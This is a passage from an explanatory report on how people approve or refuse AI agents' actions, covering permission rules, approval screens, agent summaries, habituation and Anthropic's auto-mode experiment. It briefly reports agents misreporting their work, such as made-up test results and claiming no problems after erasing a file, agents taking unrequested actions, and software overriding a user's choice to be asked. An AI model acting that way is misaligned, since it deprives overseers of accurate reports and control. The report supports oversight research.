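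Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so a company could not have identified the weakest design by asking its users how much control they had.

If the accounts agent has to ask a clerk before paying a supplier whose bank account has changed, the money is protected only if the clerk then makes a good decision. A rule that no changed account is paid until someone has phoned the supplier leaves less to the clerk's judgment, and still lets the company pay a supplier that really has moved banks.

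Yan suggests that software could also learn narrower rules, such as offering an allow rule for a person when the user keeps approving messages to them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agent permissions and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. If the clerk had approved this supplier's invoices every month for a year, the software might offer an allow rule. A rule for the supplier's name would let the forged payment through, while one for the account ending 2058 would not.

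### Who decides that an action is sensitive

Yan assigned the 18 actions to categories before the experiment began. In a real product, the user, the agent or the software around the agent has to categorise new actions as they come up.

Yan's proxy uses software to decide which actions are sent to a person. A language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels what the tool can do. Yan tried it on 120 tools, including deliberately difficult ones, and simulated a rule forbidding each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Because the proxy labels tools rather than individual calls, it would treat a payment to the supplier's old account the same as a payment to the new one.

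Users know best what they meant to ask for, but setting permissions takes work. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control agents. Twelve are designed to reduce that work, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the user's request. Eleven express the rules formally, and twelve enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

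The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested relied heavily on asking the user for approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. A log in the browser showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. The harm was small because a draft is easy to delete, but the software had overridden the user's choice to be asked.

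They also tested ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser and offered no permission settings for the browser. OpenAI's help page for the mode, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs people to ChatGPT Work, which has replaced the mode.

ChatGPT Work has separate permissions for opening a website and for taking consequential actions there. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it asks by default before opening a new website. Users can instead have ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or let it open every site, which OpenAI advises against. They can also allow or block particular sites. Even on an allowed site, ChatGPT should still ask before an action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as making a payment. For the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI also lists sharing personal information and deletion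 among the actions that need confirmation.

An agent that decides when to ask can take the whole task into account, but it can also misjudge. OpenAI tests its models on this. According to Tabbit's summary of the company's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model scored 0.98 on asking for confirmation before moving money, 0.99 before high-risk messages and 0.93 on other actions. If these are the shares of cases in which the model asked when it should have, it failed to ask about one transaction in fifty. OpenAI also says in the report that, in rare cases, the model took or attempted actions that users had not requested. The two failures could well occur together, because a model that has wrongly inferred that the user wants a payment has less reason to ask about it.

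Newer models seem to overreach less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Tenten reports that unintended behaviour on OpenAI's internal test of computer-use safety fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. These results don't measure how often the agent asks before acting. OpenAI also tells developers that Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. That helps when the agent is unsure which invoice the clerk means, but it may not help with the forged email, which contains a clear account number and gives the agent no obvious reason to ask.

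If the agent asked for approval at Sol's rate of 0.98, a company that relied on it to ask could expect about 10 of every 500 payments to go out without a request. Real payments differ from test cases, so the true number could be higher or lower. If the payment software enforced the rule instead, it would hold all 500, regardless of the agent's judgment.

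## What the reviewer is shown and what stays hidden

If the payment software holds every payment to a changed account, the clerk has a chance to refuse the forged one. Whether the clerk can tell it from a genuine payment depends on what is on the screen. Wang and colleagues list how much information the reviewer sees when deciding as one of six main choices in designing an approval step.

### Four levels of evidence

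An approval screen can show four kinds of material:

- The summary is the agent's own description of what it wants to do and why.
- The exact arguments are the values the tool will receive, such as the amount and the account number.
- The trace is the record of the steps the agent took before making the proposal.
- The source evidence is the original material behind the proposal, such as emails, invoices and supplier records.

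For the supplier payment, they would look like this:

| Level | What the clerk sees | What it reveals about the bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Pay supplier 18,400, matches purchase order" | Nothing |
| Exact arguments | 18,400 to the account ending 7731, for invoice 4471 | The new number, but not that it is new |
| Trace | A long list of searches and lookups, with the supplier's email among them | That the number came from an email, if the clerk finds the right lines |
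| Source evidence | The email with its full sender address, and the supplier file with the account ending 2058 | That the number has changed, and who appears to have asked for the change |

Only the source evidence reliably shows the change. A clerk could spot the new number among the arguments only if they remembered the old one, and the trace would contain both numbers only if the agent had happened to open the supplier file.

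Who produces each kind of material also matters. The agent writes the summary. Software records the tool calls in the trace, although many products mix in the agent's own commentary. Outsiders write much of the source evidence, and in the forged case the criminal wrote the email. By opening it, the clerk can see what the agent relied on, but not whether it is true. The supplier file is more useful for comparison because the criminal had no part in creating it.

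### What a summary leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the software's logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that was given only the report and asked what types of action the agent had taken recovered about a fifth of the log.

Summaries are meant to leave things out, and few developers want to read about every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the reports were about as incomplete in sessions that later needed human correction as in the rest, so a developer could not have used a report's omissions as a warning sign.

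Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. The reports resembled the plan more closely when the work departed further from it, though in general they were no closer to the plan than to the actual work. An accounts agent that planned to pay the supplier's usual account and then found the email might describe the payment it had planned. This is a guess, since the study covers only coding agents, and only reports written after the work.

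The study does not establish how often the reports were false. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found support for only 29 of the 66 claims the model had accepted, so they drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

Agents do sometimes give false accounts of what they did, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, for example by deleting documents or leaking passwords. Some reports described actual damage and others described security flaws. Where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that there had been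 no problems. People tend to post about agents when something has gone badly wrong, so these percentages don't describe ordinary sessions, but they do describe the sessions in which a reviewer most needs an accurate summary.

### Exact arguments with unclear effects

When the reviewer sees an action's exact arguments, the decision doesn't depend on how the agent describes it. For a payment, these arguments are fairly informative because they show how much money will be sent and to which account. But a reviewer can see the exact text of a computer command and still learn very little about what it will do.

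Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues studied. For instance, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the file. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a dense line of script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. One option was to approve the script and stop being asked about that editing command.

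The user had switched to automatic approval in 80 of the 290 cases, including a few of those 31. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent prompts that explain little lead people to allow everything.

A better prompt would show the effect of the command. Claude Code does this for file edits. Wang and colleagues note that the user reviews a "diff", which shows the lines that would be removed and added. A payment card could likewise show "2058 → 7731" for the account number, so that the clerk sees the change instead of the single number given in the bare arguments.

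Nobody can reliably tell what an unfamiliar script will do by reading it, so Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets a command run but sets its changes aside. The user then sees which files the agent created, changed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agent left them, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. A person might well miss them for the same reason. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

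This only works for actions that software can try out and take back. YoloFS still prompts the user for approval before an agent reads a sensitive file, because a password leak can't be undone. A bank transfer also can't be tried out and taken back, so the payment software has to work out the relevant facts from its records before the money moves.

### When no single step looks wrong

In the supplier case, comparing two account numbers is enough to raise suspicion. Sometimes the reviewer has to combine several facts, none of which is suspicious by itself.

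The auditor example from Hossain and colleagues is of this kind. The user had allowed only summary totals to go to the auditor, but the agent asked to send report.csv, a file it had built from raw invoice rows. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the user prohibited, what went into the file and where the file is going. The exact arguments contain only the file's name and destination, and more detail about the sending step, such as the auditor's full address, would not help.

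Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the action itself, such as when an agent tries to send a file to a prohibited recipient.

The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software outside the agent records every tool call and tracks what each file was made from. If the agent reads three documents and then writes a fourth, the software lists all three as possible sources, even if the agent copied from only one. It may therefore include a source that contributed nothing, but it is unlikely to omit one that was used.

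When the agent asks to send report.csv, the screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action. A statement above the buttons describes the combined effect: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The screen does not label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction. The reviewer can also open the recorded steps behind the statement. For the supplier payment, a similar statement might be "The account number comes from an email received three days ago, and the supplier file has a different number."

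All of this depends on a record of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% of them logged or audited the agents' actions. The study recommends treating action approval and code review as separate checks. The finished code might be correct even if the agent sent a customer file to the wrong place while writing it.

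### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues compared the ledger with three simpler screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about proposals involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. Half of the proposals were unsafe.

The screens differed in how much they showed:

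- The conventional prompt had a short description of the action.
- The arguments screen added the exact tool arguments.
- The log screen added the user's original instructions and a full list of the agent's steps in order of time.
- The ledger had the same facts as the log screen, organised around the combined effect of the action.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Gap (points) | Comprehension | Median time |
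|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with more information also refused slightly more of the sound proposals, so some of the improvement may be general caution. Caution cannot explain all of it, because these volunteers were also better at telling sound proposals from unsafe ones. The gap between the approval rates for the two grew from about 37 points to 62.

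Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The rate fell by 22.5 points between the conventional prompt and the log screen, and by another 8.3 with the ledger. The conventional prompt left out the user's restriction, so its 55% rate doesn't necessarily reflect carelessness. Someone who doesn't know that raw invoice rows are off limits has no good reason to refuse to send them. The log screen added both the restriction and the agent's history, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

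The benefit of the last step, from the log to the ledger, is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and between scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference or even done slight harm. The evidence that arranging the facts saved reading time is a little firmer. The median decision was about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

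The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to convey such a chain. The groups are too small to settle the matter, but reviewers could most use help with these cases.

The volunteers also had advantages that a finance clerk would not have. No task had more than 12 steps, so even the full log was fairly short. Half of the proposals were unsafe, which gives people a reason to stay alert, whereas a clerk might go weeks without seeing a forgery. Every statement of the combined effect was also correct.

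In real use, software would have to produce those statements, and it would make mistakes. In a separate test without volunteers, the software detected 89% of 120 violations. With access to only part of the agent's activity, it detected 64% of the cumulative violations. A reviewer who has come to rely on the statements may not look further when one is wrong or missing. The researchers say the next study needs to include deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

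### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

Longer tasks produce longer traces, and people struggle to find errors in them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, run at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. Participants mostly checked answers rather than approving actions, but like the clerk, they had to decide whether to trust work they had not watched closely.

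In the first study, people used the existing display, which combined a step-by-step description with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

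Another task was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart. According to the log, the agent had added three items in one attempt, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the website contained only two. Because the log repeated the agent's mistake, a reviewer could discover it only by looking at the cart.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

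People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The accounts agent's process would seem reasonable too, because it found the invoice, matched it to the purchase order, read the supplier's latest email and used the newest bank details. A flowchart of those steps would suggest careful work, but it wouldn't show that nobody had phoned to confirm the bank details.

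The third study tested a new display that combined the checklist with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people.

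When people missed an error, however, they were more confident in their wrong judgement with the new display (4.82 out of 7) than with the old one (3.64). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements caused this. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete also got a check mark. A payment card could easily have the same fault. "Bank details verified" might mean only that the agent had compared the account number with the one in the forged email.

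### Giving people the sources

If a trace repeats the agent's mistakes, showing people the sources themselves might help. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool that does this for web agents. They first went through 96 agent runs by hand and found that only about a quarter of the steps, three out of 12 in an average run, were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly dead ends, repeated attempts and page loading.

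HANSEL uses a language model to select the pages an answer is based on, then reopens them as live web pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, the agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. The user can see the wrong city in the search box, correct it and get new results without starting again.

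Fourteen people each checked eight of an agent's answers, four with HANSEL and four with a display of the answer, source links and the full trace. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the 112 trials. In each trial, people had to submit the right answer, either by accepting the agent's or by correcting it.

| | Links and trace | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the person's answer was right | 167.7 s | 130.4 s |
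| Right answers, all trials | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy, four more right answers in 56 trials, was not. Even with the sources open, people submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the agent had been wrong. Some may have noticed the error but failed to correct it, and a clerk who only had to refuse the payment would have an easier job.

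As in Microsoft's third study, the new display made people faster and more confident but did not clearly make them more accurate. Both studies were small, so a useful gain in accuracy remains possible. The greater confidence with HANSEL may have been partly justified, since the figure covers right answers as well as wrong ones. The increase in Microsoft's study is harder to justify because it concerns only errors that people had missed. Confidence about a missed error leaves people little reason to check further, for example by phoning the supplier about a forged payment.

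A tool that selects evidence for reviewers can leave out something they need. HANSEL missed 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence. If a similar tool left out the email about the new account, the clerk would see an invoice and a purchase order that matched. Some of HANSEL's users mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and did not examine whether those actions were correct.

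### Whether the reviewer opens the source

A link to the source is a safeguard only if the reviewer follows it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how much this matters, but its reviewer was a language model, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

The model checked drafts of short briefs, each with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each test draft and let the model look up a limited number of lines in the companies' official filings. He tested each limit on 25 faulty drafts.

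| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The zero is partly due to the scoring, because an error counted as caught only if the model replaced it with the true figure, which it could hardly know without the filing. With one lookup, the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance, so the drafts contained some clues about where to look. It still missed about two-thirds of the errors.

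In another test, the model could make as many lookups as it liked, but each had a stated cost. When Lijo told it truthfully that 30% of drafts contained an error, it caught every error. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Instructing it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. Whenever the model looked up the line that exposed an error, it corrected the figure.

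A clerk who has time to open only one source should open the source for the account number. The invoice is easier to check, but it would confirm the amount, which is correct in both the genuine and the forged case. The screen can show the riskiest detail first, with its source beside it, to make this check easier.

### Is more transparency enough?

The approval-screen experiment partly supports the idea that companies should show reviewers everything. People who saw the exact arguments, the restriction and the full log approved far fewer unsafe proposals than those who saw a short description, but they still approved about a third of the unsafe proposals.

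Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar limit in a study of 36 people who used a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a fault that made a check fail visibly, or had a silent fault that passed the checks. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, even when they were highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, while others had evidence of it but misread it.

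A forged payment is a silent fault. The clerk could recalculate the invoice total, compare the goods with the purchase order and confirm that nobody had paid the invoice already. These checks take effort and would look like a careful review in a log, but a forged payment would pass them all. The agent itself can also be the problem. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and those who got only a general warning at the start noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time.

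More material can also make the useful part harder to find. A clerk who gets the entire trace has to search for the one email that matters, which is why the log screen took more than twice as long to use as the conventional prompt. It would be better to show the few facts that could change the decision, including facts that are missing. Participants in the Microsoft studies asked to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and Hossain and colleagues also recommend showing gaps in the evidence as gaps.

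For the supplier payment, a more useful card could be quite short:

- **Payment:** 18,400 to the account ending 7731, for invoice 4471
- **Account on file:** ending 2058
- **Source of the new account:** email received three days ago (open the original)
- **Confirmed by phone, using the number on file:** no

The payment software should fill in these lines from its own records. If the agent filled them in, a forged email claiming the supplier had already confirmed the change by phone might lead the agent to enter "yes" instead of "no".

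A card like this covers only the risks the company thought of when designing it. It would not have revealed the raw invoice rows in the auditor's file, for example. It also cannot show whether the supplier really moved banks, so the clerk would still have to make the phone call.

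## How repeated approval wears down attention

A better card helps only if the clerk reads it. Most clerks will probably read the first card closely. By the five-hundredth, nearly every card they have seen has been for a genuine payment, and two separate effects make them less likely to read carefully.

Repeated approval wears down attention through habituation and the rarity effect. Habituation means that people respond less to a signal the more often they meet it. The approval card looks the same every time and the answer is almost always Approve, so clicking becomes routine. The rarity effect, known in psychology as the low-prevalence effect, means that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Habituation grows with the number of cards, while the rarity effect depends on the share of them that are bad, so it can affect even a clerk who reviews only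 one payment a week.

A company that wants to help its clerks can give each of them fewer payments to approve, but that alone doesn't make forgeries a larger share of what they review. Suppose the company makes 4,000 payments a month, 40 of them to changed accounts, and one of those 40 is forged. If it splits the 4,000 among ten clerks, each approves a tenth as many, but forgeries are still one payment in 4,000. If it instead sends a single clerk only the 40 payments to changed accounts, the number of approvals falls by 99% and the share of forgeries rises to one in 40.

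### Browser warnings and phone permissions

Researchers studied habituation to software prompts long before AI agents existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Chrome and Firefox data to measure how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. It found that people do not generally ignore warnings. Users clicked past 9% to 23% of warnings about phishing and malicious software, depending on the browser. They clicked past 33% of Firefox's warnings that it could not verify a site's security certificate, but 70.2% of Chrome's.

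Repetition may explain some of that difference. By default, Firefox remembered sites that the user had accepted, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to the same sites, so this explanation is a conjecture. They also calculate that up to 15 points of the 37-point gap could exist because Chrome blocked some important sites outright, which left fewer warnings that people would have heeded.

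Differences within Chrome are more informative, because the warning looked much the same whatever was wrong with the certificate.

| Problem with the certificate | Share of warnings | Clicked past | Time within which about half the clicks came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Name does not match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

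The most common certificate warning, for an untrusted issuer, was also the one people clicked past most often and fastest. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. They also suggest that people may pay more attention to warnings about expired certificates because those warnings come as a surprise. They usually appear on a site that worked the last time, while a site with an untrusted issuer shows the warning from the first visit. Three kinds of error are too few to tell which explanation is right.

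False alarms probably matter too. Nearly every warning about malicious software was correct, but certificate warnings often appear because a harmless site is set up badly. People who have clicked past many false alarms have some reason to expect another. Asking people to confirm their choice made little difference. Firefox required three clicks to get past its certificate warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third.

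*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied a screen that was closer to an approval card. Before installing an app, Android phones at the time listed what the app would be able to access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In a survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the list the last time they installed an app. The researchers then watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it was there.

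Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list said they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspect warning fatigue, because about 90% of apps showed such a list. One participant had worried about apps that could see her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many apps requested that access.

Habituation cannot explain everything in this study, though. The ten people who had never noticed the list could not have grown used to it. Survey respondents also understood permissions poorly, with only eight of 302 (about 3%) correctly answering all three questions about what permissions allowed. A clerk who approves a changed account may likewise have seen too many cards, or may never have known what a changed account could mean. Fewer cards would help only in the first case.

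### Missing what is rare

The research on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often the target appeared. People missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the searches and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

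*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. They look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they have adjusted to what they expect to find and are not simply being careless.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. In one, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert mammogram readers examine the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where few scans show cancer, and 12% in a set of scans where cancer was common.

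How rare each kind of target is seems to matter, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that a clerk who catches a duplicate invoice every week could easily miss the year's only forged account.

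It usually makes sense to expect what is common. Suppose a warning sign, such as an email sent late on a Sunday, is 20 times as common with forged payments as with genuine ones. A payment with this sign is about 95% likely to be forged if half of all payments are forged, but only about 17% likely if one in 100 is. A clerk who just wants to be right as often as possible should refuse the payment in the first case and approve it in the second.

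But the two possible mistakes do not cost the same. A 17% chance of losing 18,400 is an expected loss of about 3,100, far more than a phone call costs. A clerk who follows their expectations will make few mistakes, but most of them will be expensive.

The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right increased detection. These bursts also increased false alarms.

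These percentages do not transfer directly to payments. A forged account number is in plain view, and a clerk can check it by phoning the supplier, whereas a radiologist has to interpret the scan. But stopping the search early could do similar harm, because a clerk who expects a payment to be genuine has little reason to open the email. In Lijo's tests, a language model also mostly stopped checking sources once Lijo told it errors were rare.

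### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on the approval of an agent's commands, in which both effects could occur. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They answered the agent's permission prompts as they worked in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

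Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated reviewer that uses a model to allow or block the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that it had allowed. The other cells of this table follow from those figures:

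| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person as a second check on the automated reviewer would have helped little, because people also missed most of the commands it missed. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Perhaps the commands that auto mode allowed looked less dangerous, so people also found them harder to recognise.

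Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Habituation would produce this result, but there are other possible causes. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester had also learned that dangerous ones were rare, and may have been tired. The testers who saw the dangerous command late could also have included more people who click through prompts without reading them, since those people reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random.

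The 17% is arguably more worrying than the 5%, because testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six even early in a session, when they had had little time to tire. Shorter sessions might have prevented the later decline, but they would not have made these testers good reviewers. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking Approve at work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have felt that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

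### Would people do better on their own projects?

Older studies of browser warnings suggest that an artificial setting makes people less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which 57 people saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank's website. Some used their own passwords, while others played a role and used a fake one. Overall, 53% clicked past the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. In another study, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

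Anthropic's testers were in a similar position, since the code was not theirs and they had a task to complete, so the true rate for developers working on their own projects is probably higher than 13.6%. The experiment gives no way to estimate how much higher, and developers with real deadlines face pressures the testers did not.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscribers, which claimed that auto mode catches more than manual review. This interest is no reason to disbelieve the counts, but the company did choose what to measure and report. Small changes in the method would not reverse a difference as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

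The article's most important omission is how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, they refused dangerous commands about 11 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. If they refused 10%, the difference was less than four points, and they could hardly tell the two apart. The article also omits how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, so its comparison covers dangerous commands that were allowed but not harmless ones that were blocked.

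In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about agent security, accepts the main conclusion that asking people to click OK every few steps will not make them behave safely. He also points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment measured how people respond to prompts that interrupt their work, and they may behave quite differently when they sit down to review one important change.

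### Why other reviewers did better

People refused far more bad actions in the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues and in Yan's simulated day of email and travel.

| Experiment | Bad proposals | What participants were doing | Bad proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, barest prompt | 6 of 12 | Reviewing proposals | 45% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | Supervising an assistant | 60% |
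| Anthropic | 1 per session, among up to 50 or more | Coding | 13.6% |

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study had nothing to do but review, and a session lasted only about 20 minutes, which left hardly any time for habituation. Bad proposals were also so common that anyone who had just approved five in a row had good reason to suspect the sixth.

The prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were doing another job. They could approve a prompt and carry on, but to refuse one they had to stop and work out what was wrong. Only one command in the session was dangerous, and nothing else in the session had led them to expect it.

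The experiments also used different people and different kinds of bad action, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from rarity, repetition or divided attention. An unrequested lounge pass may be easier to recognise as a problem than a destructive line of code. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently from their volunteers, and they want future studies to vary how common the violations are.

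A finance clerk falls somewhere between the two groups. If approving payments is the clerk's main job, their attention is less divided than a coder's. But forged payments could be much rarer than the dangerous command in Anthropic's sessions, and the clerk will see the same card for years.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Records of everyday use avoid the problem of an artificial setting, but they don't show which approvals were mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%.

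Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high means many users are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but most of the prompts are for routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Users of the same product also review plans, and they refuse 39% of those, so people who click through command prompts are still willing to refuse something else. Plans are written in ordinary language that users can compare with what they wanted, and they come up much less often than command prompts. But a refusal may only mean that the user wants a different approach, so the 39% is not evidence that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

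Many users have changed their settings to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a short Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

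The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. When someone gets tired of approving Python commands and writes a rule to allow them, the agent runs those commands without review, and they no longer count toward the approval rate. If the most impatient users do this, the rate could fall even as people review less of what the agent does.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Some users who stop approving individual actions may be supervising in another way. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much independence people give Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used the product for roughly 750 sessions.

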